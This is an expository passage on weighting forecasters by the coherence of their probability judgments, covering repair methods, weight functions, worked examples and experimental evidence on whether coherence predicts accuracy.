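Repairing each judge separately improved the slope on all five panels, which the theorem does not guarantee. Pooling increased this improvement only for stocks, and it canceled the improvement entirely for economic indicators. Plain averaging does not change the slope, because it replaces the judges' answers to each question with their mean.

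These gains in slope are better evidence for repair than the Brier scores, but they have the same possible explanation. "Or" questions come true more often than "and" questions, so correcting conjunction and disjunction fallacies tends to raise the slope even if the judge knows nothing about the events. If half the compound questions were of each type, the imaginary judge who used only logic would have a slope of about 0.18, higher than the slope of the original answers on any panel. There were also few separate outcomes, because except for stocks, each panel's questions were all built from the same ten basic events. Adding more judges therefore could not show whether repair would have helped as much if those events had turned out differently.

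## How are judges weighted by their coherence, and how much does it help?

Predd and colleagues gave every answer equal weight when they pooled the forecasts of their five panels, even if the judge who gave it was very incoherent. Coherence weighting gives more influence to judges with low incoherence scores. Collins and colleagues note that most methods that weight judges by performance require either an extra task or a record of each judge's past performance. Coherence weighting requires neither, as long as each judge has answered at least two logically related questions.

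### Turning incoherence into weights

The organizer first repairs each judge's answers separately with CAP, which also gives the judge's ι. A weight function then converts ι into a weight, ω, that falls as ι rises. The panel's probability is the weighted average of the repaired answers:

ȳ = (ω₁y₁ + ω₂y₂ + … + ωₙyₙ) / (ω₁ + ω₂ + … + ωₙ).

Collins and colleagues give two reasons for averaging the repaired answers instead of the originals. Repair improves accuracy, and it makes the effect of the weights easier to see. Without repair, a weighted average might beat the plain average only because it is more coherent.

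They compare three weight functions from earlier work. The exponential function comes from a 2011 paper by Guanchun Wang and others on forecasts of a US presidential election:

ω = e^(−βι).

The standardized linear difference, which *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* introduced, compares each judge with the least coherent member of the panel, whose score is ι_max:

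ω = [(ι_max − ι) / ι_max]^β.

The rank function uses only the order of the judges, from most to least coherent. It comes from *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019), and Collins and colleagues added the exponent:

ω = (1 / rank)^β.

The organizer chooses the tuning parameter, β. If β is 0, every judge has a weight of 1 and the result is the equal-weight average. As β increases, the influence of less coherent judges shrinks, until only the most coherent judge or judges affect the result.

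Suppose Omar, Nadia and a third judge, Viktor, form a panel on the Moon questions. Omar's ι is 0 and Nadia's is 0.173. Viktor gives 0.4 to Armstrong, 0.8 to Aldrin and 0.6 to "Armstrong or Aldrin". His first two answers sum to 1.2, a gap of 0.6 from the third. Repair moves his answers to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and his ι is 0.346. After repair, the three judges' probabilities for Armstrong are 0.65, 0.60 and 0.20.

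| Weight function | Omar | Nadia | Viktor | Panel's probability for Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Exponential, β = 10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Standardized linear difference, β = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Rank, β = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Rank, β = 10 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.65 |

Viktor is the only one who thinks it was probably Aldrin. He is also the least coherent, so every weighting scheme moves the panel's judgment toward Armstrong.

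With the exponential function, a judge's weight depends only on that judge's own ι. At β = 10, the weight halves with every additional 0.07 of incoherence. At β = 1, halving it takes 0.69, so the penalty is very mild. The most incoherent possible answers to the three Moon questions are 1, 1 and 0, which have an ι of about 1.15. At β = 1, a judge who gave them would still have almost a third of Omar's weight.

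With the standardized linear difference, the weights also depend on the least coherent judge. If a fourth judge with an ι of 0.8 joined the panel, Nadia's weight would rise from 0.50 to 0.78 and Viktor's from 0 to 0.57, although neither had changed an answer. The least coherent judge gets a weight of zero, so on a panel of two this function gives all the weight to the more coherent judge. If every judge is perfectly coherent, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no weights.

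The rank function ignores how far apart the judges' scores are. If the three scores were 0, 0.01 and 0.02, it would still give weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, whereas the exponential function at β = 10 would give 1, 0.90 and 0.82. Tied judges each get the average of their ranks, so three judges tied for first each have a rank of 2.

Repair is guaranteed to improve the Brier score, but no weighting scheme is. The equal-weight average of the repaired Moon answers is already coherent, and the dominance theorem rules out any other set of answers that scores at least as well in every case. For example, if Aldrin had been the first man on the Moon, equal weights would have given him a probability of 0.27, while exponential weights with β = 10 would have given him 0.04. Weighting helps only if the more coherent judges tend to know more, and experiments have to establish whether they do.

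### The first experiments

According to Collins and colleagues, Predd and colleagues' 2008 paper on incoherent and abstaining experts showed that coherence weighting improved group forecasts about sports and economics. Wang, Kulkarni and Poor (2009), in *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty*, stated the weighting rule explicitly and argued that more coherent judges should have larger weights. They compared Brier scores on real and simulated forecasts. They also added a version that updates the weights as it runs, for panels whose forecasts must be combined in real time.

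The Moon questions come from the 2013 experiments by Karvetski and colleagues in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. They asked 58 psychology undergraduates to each give probabilities for 240 statements, four on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. The four on the Moon landing were that the first man on the Moon was Armstrong, that it was not Armstrong, that it was Aldrin, and that it was either Armstrong or Aldrin.

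In the first experiment, 30 students judged one randomly chosen statement from a topic and then went through all the other topics before returning to that topic. In the second, 28 students judged all four statements on a topic in a row. Collins and colleagues call these the spaced and grouped conditions.

Karvetski and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy, measured by the Brier score, by up to 30% over a simple equal-weight average. The method both repairs and weights the judgments, so the 30% appears to include the gain from repair, but Mandel and colleagues describe the weighting as improving accuracy more than unweighted methods did.

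Weighting worked better in the spaced condition. Students who see the four statements together can make their numbers add up without knowing anything about the Moon landing. Spacing makes this harder, because few students can remember a number they gave 60 questions earlier. The conditions were separate experiments with about 30 students each, so differences between the two groups could also explain part of the result.

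### Why it helped to ignore one of the rules

Karvetski and colleagues tried several ways of calculating ι. The most effective used only the additivity rule, P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B), and ignored the complement rule, P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Collins and colleagues explain that ignoring the complement rule helped because some students who had no idea answered 50% to both a statement and its denial, which satisfies that rule perfectly.

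Suppose one judge gives 0.5 to all four Moon statements. A better-informed judge gives 0.9 to Armstrong, 0.3 to "not Armstrong", 0.1 to Aldrin and 1.0 to "Armstrong or Aldrin", so the only contradiction is between Armstrong and "not Armstrong". The table shows how the choice of rules changes their scores. The weights use the exponential function with β = 10.

| Rules used for ι | ι of the informed judge | ι of the 50% judge | Weight of the 50% judge, relative to the informed judge |
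|---|---|---|---|
| Complement only | 0.141 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Complement and additivity | 0.155 | 0.316 | 0.20 |
| Additivity only | 0 | 0.289 | 0.06 |

Weighting by the complement rule alone would give the judge who knows nothing four times as much influence as the informed judge. Using both rules mostly fixes this, but the informed judge still loses weight for a slip that the other judge avoided by not trying to estimate the probabilities. Dropping the complement rule removes this penalty.

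Judges can also satisfy the additivity rule by habit. Someone who answers 0 to "Armstrong", "Aldrin" and "Armstrong or Aldrin" satisfies it, because 0 + 0 = 0. If they also answered 0 to "not Armstrong", they would violate the complement rule. The best set of rules therefore depends on which habits are common among the judges, and in these experiments the habit that mattered seems to have been answering 50%.

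The extra questions also take up judges' time. If an organizer cares only about Armstrong, the other three answers are used only to check and adjust that one. *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting* (Olson and Karvetski, 2013) tested a shorter version in which only one probability in each set was of interest, and reported that two additional judgments per question were enough to improve on a simple average.

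### Testing many versions at once

A decade later, Collins and colleagues reanalyzed the students' answers to find out which weight function, which value of β and how many judges work best. They scored accuracy with mean absolute error (MAE), which makes the contribution of the weights easy to isolate. If a statement is true and the weights are scaled to add up to one, the error of the weighted average is

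1 − Σ ωᵢyᵢ = Σ ωᵢ(1 − yᵢ).

The right-hand side is the weighted average of the judges' own errors, and the same holds for false statements. With equal weights, the panel's error is therefore the average of its members' errors, regardless of the panel's size. Coherence weights reduce the error only if judges with larger weights have smaller errors. In the Moon example, the judges' errors for Armstrong are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.80, which average 0.52 with equal weights and 0.37 with exponential weights at β = 10.

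To study panels of different sizes, Collins and colleagues used bootstrap resampling. They drew students at random from one experiment, allowing repeats, and added them to a panel one at a time until it had 100 members. They repeated this 1,000 times for each experiment. At every panel size they tried all three weight functions with β set to 1, 10 and 100. They also tried weighting students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, which helped much less than using coherence on the topic being judged.

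When the weights came from the topic being judged, every combination of function and β gave a lower average error than equal weights for panels of more than two members. The largest reduction was 21.4%, for panels of 100 using the rank function with β = 100. Both the weighted and the unweighted averages used repaired answers, so this gain comes from the weights alone.

The improvement was also consistent across the simulated panels, especially in the spaced condition.

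| | Spaced | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of two-member panels in which weighting beat equal weights | Over 82% | Over 59% |
| Panel size at which weighting beat equal weights in all 1,000 simulations | 11 | 27 |

Most of the gain from adding judges came within the first ten. Increasing β from 1 to 10 helped more than increasing it from 10 to 100. The standardized linear difference at β = 1 did best on spaced panels of fewer than five judges, but its accuracy declined as panels grew beyond four. Giving one judge zero weight is strong selection in a panel of three but hardly any in a panel of a hundred.

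The results for very large panels are harder to interpret. A panel of 100 drawn from 30 students contains only about 29 different people, so the simulation cannot show how 100 different students would have done. With β = 100, almost all the weight goes to whoever is most coherent on each topic, so the 21.4% figure is close to the result of consulting only the most coherent students in the whole experiment on each topic.

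Some of the gain may also come from measuring error with MAE. Collins and colleagues observe that a large β often leads to answers that are both coherent and certain, such as 1, 0 and 1. This resembles extremizing, or deliberately pushing a panel's probabilities toward 0 or 1. Students who were certain were usually right, which lowered the average error. But some were certain and wrong, and their errors were large, so a higher β also slightly reduced the share of panels that improved.

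Because MAE is not a proper score, it also rewards judges who round their opinions up to certainty without good grounds. A weighting scheme that mainly favored such judges would score well on MAE but poorly on the Brier score. Favoring these judges cannot explain the whole effect, because Karvetski and colleagues found improvements in the same data with the Brier score.

### Turtle Island

Collins and colleagues also reanalyzed four experiments, with 2,858 participants, that Charley Wu and others published in 2017. The experiments concerned a fictional island with two species of turtle, Bayosians and Freqosians, which look identical but differ in how often they carry particular forms of two genes. One gene has forms D and E, and the other has forms L and M.

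Half the participants learned how common each species was and how often each species carried each form of the genes. From this they judged how common each form was among all turtles, and how likely a turtle with a given form was to be a Bayosian. The other half were told what the first half had to work out, and judged what the first half had been told.

Suppose, for example, that 30% of the turtles are Bayosians, and that 80% of Bayosians and 20% of Freqosians carry the E form. The share of all turtles with the E form is then

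0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38,

and the probability that a turtle with the E form is a Bayosian is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. The second calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability.

These judgments involve products of probabilities, so the coherent answers do not form a convex set, which makes repair harder than for the Moon questions. To make the computation manageable, Collins and colleagues repaired the conditional and unconditional probabilities separately, using software for nonlinear problems. They treated any ι of 0.01 or less as zero because participants could not enter their answers with full precision. They then ran the same simulations as for the general-knowledge questions, keeping the four experiments and the two kinds of task separate.

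The largest reduction in MAE relative to equal weights was 38.0%, for panels of 100 judges weighted using the standardized linear difference with β = 10. This is more impressive than the same reduction would be on true-or-false questions, because the true values here are probabilities between 0 and 1. Judges can err on both sides of them, so the equal-weight average already cancels some of the error. Judges also gain nothing under MAE by exaggerating.

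Here too, adding judges beyond about ten made little difference. This is better evidence of diminishing returns than the student data, because each simulation could draw on several hundred people.

However, this task is unusually favorable to coherence weighting. All the information needed was on the screen, so anyone who could apply Bayes' theorem to it would be both coherent and correct. An analyst forecasting whether a ceasefire will last also needs knowledge of the war, which skill with probabilities does not provide. The gains in forecasting may therefore be smaller.

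### When a large β backfires

On Turtle Island, increasing β improved accuracy only up to a point. For participants who received the species and gene frequencies, panels of 100 did worse than panels of 25 when β was 100. Collins and colleagues found that this was because the larger panel size slightly increased the number of panels with an error below 0.05, but increased the number with an error between 0.20 and 0.25 by more.

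Four participants, across three of the experiments, answered 50% to every question. These answers satisfy Bayes' theorem, because all these probabilities could be 50% on the same island. The four therefore had an ι of zero, although their mean error was about 0.25. Larger panels were more likely to include at least one of them.

Under the exponential function, someone who answers 50% throughout has a weight of 1 and can do a lot of damage when β is large. At β = 100, a participant who reasons well but makes small slips, with an ι of 0.05, has a weight of e^(−5), or about 0.007, so the person answering 50% outweighs almost 150 such participants. At β = 10, the careful participant's weight is 0.61, and the person answering 50% outweighs fewer than two of them.

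Collins and colleagues suggest excluding people who give the same answer to every question, but think this is unlikely to be enough. They also suggest designing the questions so that such habits do not produce coherent answers.

### Choosing a function without knowing the answers

Collins and colleagues conclude that no single method is best, but they recommend the exponential function. It beat equal weights most often in the simulations, and it allows a milder penalty than the rank function. For Turtle Island, they found that the exponential function worked best with either large panels and β = 10 or panels of about 10 to 25 and β = 100.

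The 21.4% and 38.0% figures are each the best result from a grid of combinations. Each kind of panel had 1,800 weighted combinations, made up of 100 panel sizes, three functions, three values of β and two sources of weights. Collins and colleagues could identify the best one because they knew the true answers. Someone who doesn't yet know the outcomes has to choose a function and β in advance, and should usually expect a smaller gain.

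One winning combination is the rank function with β = 100, and the other is the standardized linear difference with β = 10. Data from one kind of task are therefore a poor guide to the best settings for another.

Resampling makes the results look more precise than they are. In the student data, the standard errors were below 0.001 in more than 99% of the simulations, but that is because each simulation was run 1,000 times. All the runs drew from the same 58 students, who answered the same 60 topics, so they cannot show how much the results would change with other students and topics. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, since coherence weights beat equal weights on both tasks under nearly all settings that used the question's own coherence.

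A simpler option is to average the estimates of only the judges whose ι is zero. Collins and colleagues expect this to perform much like the rank function with β = 100, but they leave it to future research, along with the question of how much incoherence to tolerate.

### Other ways to weight judges

If judges have already made forecasts with known outcomes, an organizer can weight the judges by their track record. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measured how much each judge contributed to the group's accuracy and built a weighted average from the judges whose contribution was positive. This outperformed unweighted averages in a test on 1,233 judges who had forecast almost 200 current events. Roger Cooke's method instead weights experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers the organizer knows.

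Collins and colleagues describe their own best gains as comparable to those from these two methods. But the figures come from different judges and tasks, so we can't tell from them which method would do best on the same panel. A new panel has no track record, but an organizer can measure its members' coherence on the first day. The organizer could also use both, starting with coherence weights and relying more on track records as outcomes arrive.

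A third method, which also needs no outcomes, gives more weight to judges who agree with the rest of the panel. After repair, Nadia's answers to the Moon questions are 0.14 from the panel's average, Omar's are 0.33 away and Viktor's 0.44. If we put these distances into the exponential function with β = 10, Nadia gets 83% of the total weight, whereas Omar gets 83% if we use incoherence scores.

Each method makes mistakes that the other can avoid. Weighting by agreement gives less weight to an expert who is right when everyone else is wrong, while weighting by coherence leaves that expert at full weight. But weighting by agreement can reduce the influence of someone who answers 50% to every question, provided most of the panel is better informed.

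*Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* proposes weights based on judges' predictions of what their peers will say, to address the problem of shared information. If ten analysts have read the same newspaper article about a ceasefire and one has also spoken to a general, the plain average in effect counts the article ten times and the conversation once. Coherence weights don't fix this, because all ten can be perfectly coherent while relying on the same article.

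## Does a judge's coherence show that the judge is accurate?

Weighting judges by coherence can improve a panel's forecast only if more coherent judges also tend to be more accurate. Psychologists looked for this connection in the 1980s, long before anyone weighted judges by coherence, but did not find it at first.

### Studies that found no link

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (2009), the psychologist George Wright and his co-authors Bolger and Rowe liken coherence to the reliability of a measuring instrument and calibration to its validity. A meter stick that is really 99 cm long gives reliable measurements that are all wrong, while an elastic ruler gives unreliable measurements that are usually wrong too. By this argument, a coherent judge may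 or may not be well calibrated, but an incoherent judge cannot be, so coherence and calibration should be somewhat correlated.

According to Collins and colleagues, Wright's studies with Peter Ayton in 1987, and with others in 1988 and 1994, found no consistent correlation between coherence and accuracy across several tasks and levels of expertise. In the 1988 study, students forecast near-future events, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar in the next two months. The coherence of their forecasts did not correlate significantly with their calibration.

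The 1988 study also tried to produce coherent forecasts for "A and B" by multiplying each student's probability for A by their probability for B given A. These forecasts were no better calibrated than the students' direct estimates. In *Coherence, Calibration, and Expertise in Judgmental Probability Forecasting* (Wright, Rowe and colleagues, 1994), self-rated snooker experts judged "A or B" more coherently than self-rated novices did, but a judge's incoherence was again unrelated to their calibration.

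In their 2009 review, Wright and colleagues explain that the calculated forecasts failed because multiplying biased answers magnifies the bias. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.8 to A and 0.8 to B given A, when both should be 0.7. Each answer is 0.10 too high, but their product, 0.64, is 0.15 above the correct value of 0.49. This does not conflict with the dominance theorem, which covers the Brier score of the coherent answers nearest to the original ones. Calculating one answer from two others gives a coherent set, but usually not the nearest one.

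### Why these studies could have missed a link

Collins and colleagues object that the studies had too few participants to detect a correlation reliably. The 1988 study, for example, compared 36 students' calibration when they answered in probabilities and in odds. If the true correlation is 0.2, a study of that size has about a 21% chance of finding a statistically significant result. To detect it four times out of five, researchers would need about 194 people.

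Their other objection is that the studies' coherence measure averaged errors with their signs, so errors in opposite directions canceled. The accuracy measure avoided this by squaring each error. Suppose a judge's probabilities for the parts add up to 0.3 more than the probability of the whole on one topic and 0.3 less on another. The average error is zero, the same as for a judge who never breaks a rule. The cancellation was probably incomplete, because most people's errors run mainly in one direction, but it would still have weakened any correlation between coherence and accuracy.

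Calibration is also a poor test of whether coherent judges know more, because it pools answers to different questions. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for 40 statements and their denials.

| Answers to the two sides | Number of pairs | True statements given 0.6 | True statements given 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 10 | – | 10 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
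| Total | 40 | 24 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

Exactly 60% of the statements that got 0.6 are true, and so are 40% of those that got 0.4. The forecaster is therefore perfectly calibrated but incoherent on half the pairs, which the argument about rulers implies is impossible. Someone who answers 50% to every statement and its denial is both coherent and perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about which statements are true.

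These problems make the early results weak evidence against a link between coherence and accuracy. They don't show that there is one.

### Studies that found a link

Collins and colleagues cite several later studies with positive results, but some of these did not measure the coherence of probabilities. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested an index that does not use the correct answers. It rises when a person responds differently to different cases and falls when they respond differently to the same case on two occasions.

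In one experiment, 20 students did sums and multiplications in their heads under time pressure, and each problem came up twice. The students' ranking by the index had a correlation of 0.46 with their ranking by accuracy. In the other experiment, 12 experienced golfers putted toward a target from nine starting points, and the correlation was 0.68. Both figures are very imprecise because so few people took part. For the golfers, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

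The index also rewards consistency, which is different from obeying the rules of probability. A thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high would score well on it. Weiss and colleagues also measured how well each student's answers followed the overall pattern of addition or multiplication, which is closer to logical coherence. That measure had almost no correlation with accuracy.

Reviewers disagree about a 2012 study of college students by Weaver and Stewart. Collins and colleagues count it among the studies that found a correlation between coherence and accuracy, while Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, list it among those that found only weak connections. Both descriptions would fit a small positive correlation. Weaver and Stewart also measured intelligence, which correlated on average 0.17 with accuracy and 0.28 with coherence. If intelligence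 were the only thing connecting coherence with accuracy, their correlation would be only about 0.17 × 0.28, or 0.05.

Two other studies looked at probability judgments directly. In 2012, Tsai and Kirlik reported correlations between coherence and accuracy in forecasts of who would win the 2011 Major League Baseball series. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* found that more coherent judges were more accurate on a mix of forecasts and questions about events with known distributions.

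When researchers measure coherence and accuracy on the same answers, some of the correlation is automatic. A judge's total squared error is always at least ι², so a judge with an ι of 0.3 must have a total squared error of at least 0.09. Repair removes this part of the error, so the automatic correlation is no reason to weight judges differently afterward. Suppose another judge had originally given Nadia's repaired answers about the Moon. That judge would have been more coherent and more accurate than Nadia, but after repair their answers would be identical, and it would make no difference which of them got more weight. A correlation supports weighting only if incoherent judges are still less accurate after repair. Collins and colleagues' results meet this condition, because they compared weighted and unweighted averages of repaired answers.

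### Superforecasters

Mellers and colleagues started with people known to be accurate and tested their reasoning. Their subjects came from forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of people in these tournaments answered questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. Each year, the organizers named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together.

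The researchers ran two surveys six months apart. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments and 92 undergraduates. The second had 67, 90 and 186, and included five problems that require Bayes' theorem. In one of them, 1% of 40-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women who have cancer and for 9.6% of women who don't. The probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

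(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078.

The table shows the share of each group whose answer was within one percentage point of the correct one.

| Problem | Correct answer | Superforecasters | Other forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked engine part | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Ball from one of two urns | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Breast cancer | 8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
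| Cookie from one of two jars | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV test | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |

On every problem, superforecasters were more likely than other people to be right. But when they got a problem wrong, they were usually as far off as others who got it wrong. The groups differed mainly in how many people knew or applied the rule.

The first survey asked people to choose which information to collect. In one task, subjects chose between two medical tests for a patient who probably had one disease but might have another. One test was more likely to come out positive for the probable disease, but the other was better at telling the two diseases apart. Among superforecasters, 77% chose the better test, compared with 63% of the other forecasters and 54% of undergraduates. In another task, subjects chose two of four pieces of evidence. Superforecasters picked a useful pair 41% of the time,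 compared with 36% for the other forecasters and 32% for undergraduates, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

These results show that very accurate forecasters are better than most people at reasoning with probabilities. They are less informative about coherence weighting because the problems test whether people can apply a rule to given numbers, whereas ι measures whether a judge's own forecasts agree with one another. The groups also differed in ways other than accuracy. Some superforecasters had training in probability or statistics, and all had worked in teams, while the comparison forecasters had worked alone and received no training in probabilistic reasoning.

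Comparing the top 2% with everyone else also makes the link look more useful than it would be for choosing forecasters. Suppose 2% of a large crowd are superforecasters and the rest do as well on the cancer problem as the ordinary forecasters did. Among people who solve it, the share of superforecasters is

(0.02 × 0.40) / (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.18) ≈ 0.04.

A correct answer doubles the chance that someone is a superforecaster, but only from 2% to about 4%.

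Mellers and colleagues also combined coherence with two other measures, both from a task in which people translated phrases such as "almost certain" into numbers. One was how narrow a range of numbers a person gave for each phrase, and the other was how far apart they placed the most extreme phrases. The combined score correlated at 0.46 with being a superforecaster in the first survey and 0.60 in the second, or 0.73 and 0.84 after adjusting for the unreliability of the tests. Coherence is only one of the score's three parts, and it correlated only weakly with the other two (0.08 to 0.25). Mellers and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weak links because their participants did not differ enough in skill.

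### Tests for choosing forecasters

Researchers have since built tests that try to identify good forecasters before they have made any forecasts. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire on how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. Ho's 2020 dissertation, *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation*, lists the areas the scale was meant to cover, which are questions with two or three possible outcomes, time horizons, distances and probability intervals. Distance and time also constrain probabilities. An earthquake within 50 miles of a city cannot be more probable than one within 100 miles, and a ceasefire cannot be more likely to last until December than until June. Ho also describes generating items automatically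 to produce several versions of the test, so that people are less likely to see the same questions twice.

Ho and colleagues gave the scale to participants in three forecasting tournaments with prizes or other incentives, one on a public website. In all three, people with higher scores made more accurate forecasts. The scale also explained differences in accuracy better than any other personal characteristic they measured. This is the most direct evidence that coherence predicts accuracy in forecasting, because the forecasts were about real events and coherence was measured separately from the forecasts.

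A team led by Mark Himmelstein at the Forecasting Research Institute presents a broader, one-hour test in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. The test as a whole explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to base rates (how common something is to begin with, such as the 1% in the cancer problem) were among the abilities that predicted accuracy. Both did so even after the researchers controlled for traditional measures of general intelligence. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) choose tests to suit the person taking them, because a test that picks out weak forecasters may not separate good ones from the very best.

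Coherence is one of several predictors of a judge's accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, group it with other features of how people forecast, such as how often they update, and find that measures based on past accuracy predict best. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, likewise find that people who have been highly accurate tend to remain so. They also find that intelligence consistently predicts accuracy, although Mellers and colleagues cite a correlation of only 0.23 from the geopolitical tournaments.

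Another option is to ask people what they think other forecasters will say, or to compare their forecasts with the crowd's. An article about the one-hour test in the newsletter Telling the Future, also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, reports that such measures work almost as well as scoring forecasts against the outcomes. They normally require a large sample of other people's forecasts, but a coherence test does not. Coherence is therefore most useful when an organizer has no record of past forecasts and no crowd to compare with. An organizer who has a good record should rely mainly on that.

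### Two routes from coherence to accuracy

Collins and colleagues propose two reasons why coherent judges might be more accurate. One, which they call the causal route, is that the same reasoning produces both coherence and accuracy. On Turtle Island, for example, anyone who applied Bayes' theorem properly was both coherent and accurate, and anyone who misapplied it was usually neither.

In the diagnostic route, knowing the answer makes a judge coherent. Someone who knows that Armstrong was the first man on the Moon will give coherent answers about it even if they have never heard of additivity. Coherence therefore helps the organizer find such judges, even though it is not what makes them accurate.

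How well coherence identifies judges who know the answer depends on how often people who don't know it are coherent too. Suppose 30 students in a class of 100 know the answer and are all coherent. If the other 70 see the related questions together, perhaps 42 of them are coherent as well, so only 30 of the 72 coherent students, or 42%, know the answer. If the questions are far apart, perhaps only 14 of the 70 are coherent, so 30 of the 44 coherent students, or 68%, know the answer. Collins and colleagues think this is why weighting worked better in the general-knowledge experiment that spaced the questions out.

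The two routes can operate together. A student who is sure about Armstrong can use the rules of probability to work out that it wasn't Aldrin. But a biologist who had studied the turtles on a real island might know how common each gene is without using Bayes' theorem. Collins and colleagues expect forecasting to involve both. For example, an analyst who forecasts a ceasefire may need to know what the generals want, and also to combine the chance that peace talks succeed with the chance that the ceasefire lasts if they do.

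### Coherence on other questions

The two routes differ in whether a judge's coherence on one question should predict accuracy on another. Collins and colleagues call a judge's coherence on the question being aggregated "endogenous" and coherence on other questions "exogenous". If coherence comes from understanding Bayes' theorem, it should carry over to other problems that need the theorem, but if it comes from knowing who walked on the Moon first, it should help little in predicting whether the judge knows the capital of Australia.

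For general knowledge questions, Collins and colleagues weighted each student's answers on a topic by the student's average incoherence on the other 59 topics. When related questions were together, the weighting made almost no reliable difference to the size of the error. When they were far apart, it reduced the error a little, though the effect of adding more judges was erratic. The weighted average beat the equal-weight average in most simulated panels, but usually by a small margin.

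For Turtle Island, they weighted each person's judgments of simple probabilities, such as the share of turtles with a certain gene, by how incoherent that person's conditional judgments were, and vice versa. This reduced the error in most cases, but much less than weighting each kind of judgment by the person's coherence on that same kind. This suggests that even on these problems, a person's coherence differed a good deal between the two kinds of judgment.

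This is weaker support for the two routes than it may seem. Collins and colleagues developed the explanation from the same data, so they did not predict the pattern in advance. The comparison also changes both the route and the similarity of the tasks. Both kinds of Turtle Island question concerned the same turtles and used the same theorem, whereas the general-knowledge topics had little to do with one another. Coherence might carry over better between any two similar tasks, whatever the route. One could check this by weighting judges on the Moon question by their coherence on other questions about space travel. Collins and colleagues suspect that such topic-specific weights would work better, but leave the test to future research.

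*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* also found that weighting helped more on the questions used to calculate the weights than on unrelated ones. Yet the Coherence Forecasting Scale, which is purely exogenous, predicted accuracy in three tournaments. Forecasting may depend more on reasoning than answering a quiz does. A purpose-built test may also measure understanding of the rules better than an average ι, which is also affected by factual knowledge and answering habits.

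Collins and colleagues suggest that variation in a judge's coherence across topics could help to separate knowledge of the probability rules from knowledge of the topics. A judge who is coherent on every topic probably understands the rules, while one who is coherent on only some may know the answers on those and be guessing on the rest. This second judge can't be told apart by average coherence from one who is slightly incoherent on everything.

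### Coherent judges who are wrong

Both routes can mislead an organizer, because some judges are coherent without reasoning well or knowing the answer. Collins and colleagues call these judges false positives, by analogy with a medical test that gives a positive result for a healthy patient.

Some false positives come from incidental coherence, or coherence that results from a response habit. The clearest case is the four Turtle Island participants who answered 50% to everything, which harmed large panels when β was 100. Even a few such people can affect many large panels. If the 2,858 participants were divided evenly among the four experiments and the two kinds of task, each simulation drew from roughly 360 people. One person who always answered 50% would then appear in about 7% of panels of 25 and about 24% of panels of 100.

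Removing everyone who answers 50% has a drawback too. Collins and colleagues point out that 50% is sometimes the right answer, for example when a judge has no idea whether a statement is true. But this judge's coherence shouldn't be treated as a sign of knowledge.

A confident false expert, such as a judge who is certain that Aldrin was the first person to walk on the moon, can do more damage. Asking more questions about the landing would not expose the error as long as the judge answered consistently.

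How much harm false experts do depends on how common they are among the confident judges. Suppose a share c of the panel is certain and coherent, and the rest are unsure and less coherent. Let r be the share of the certain judges who are right, and m the average probability that the unsure judges give to the correct answer. With equal weights, the panel's probability for the correct answer is cr + (1 − c)m. With a very large β, only the certain judges count, and it is r. The change is

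r − [cr + (1 − c)m] = (1 − c)(r − m).

Weighting therefore helps when r is greater than m and hurts when r is smaller. Suppose 40% of a panel is certain. On an ordinary question, three quarters of the certain judges might be right, while the unsure judges give the correct answer 0.55 on average. Weighting then raises the panel's probability for the correct answer from 0.63 to 0.75. But if the question is whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, three quarters of the certain judges might be sure that it's Sydney. If the unsure judges give Canberra 0.40 on average, weighting lowers the panel's probability for Canberra from 0.34 to 0.25. In the general-knowledge experiments, students who were certain were usually right, which is one reason weighting worked there. An organizer who cannot check the answers to a new question cannot directly tell whether the certain judges are usually right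 about it.

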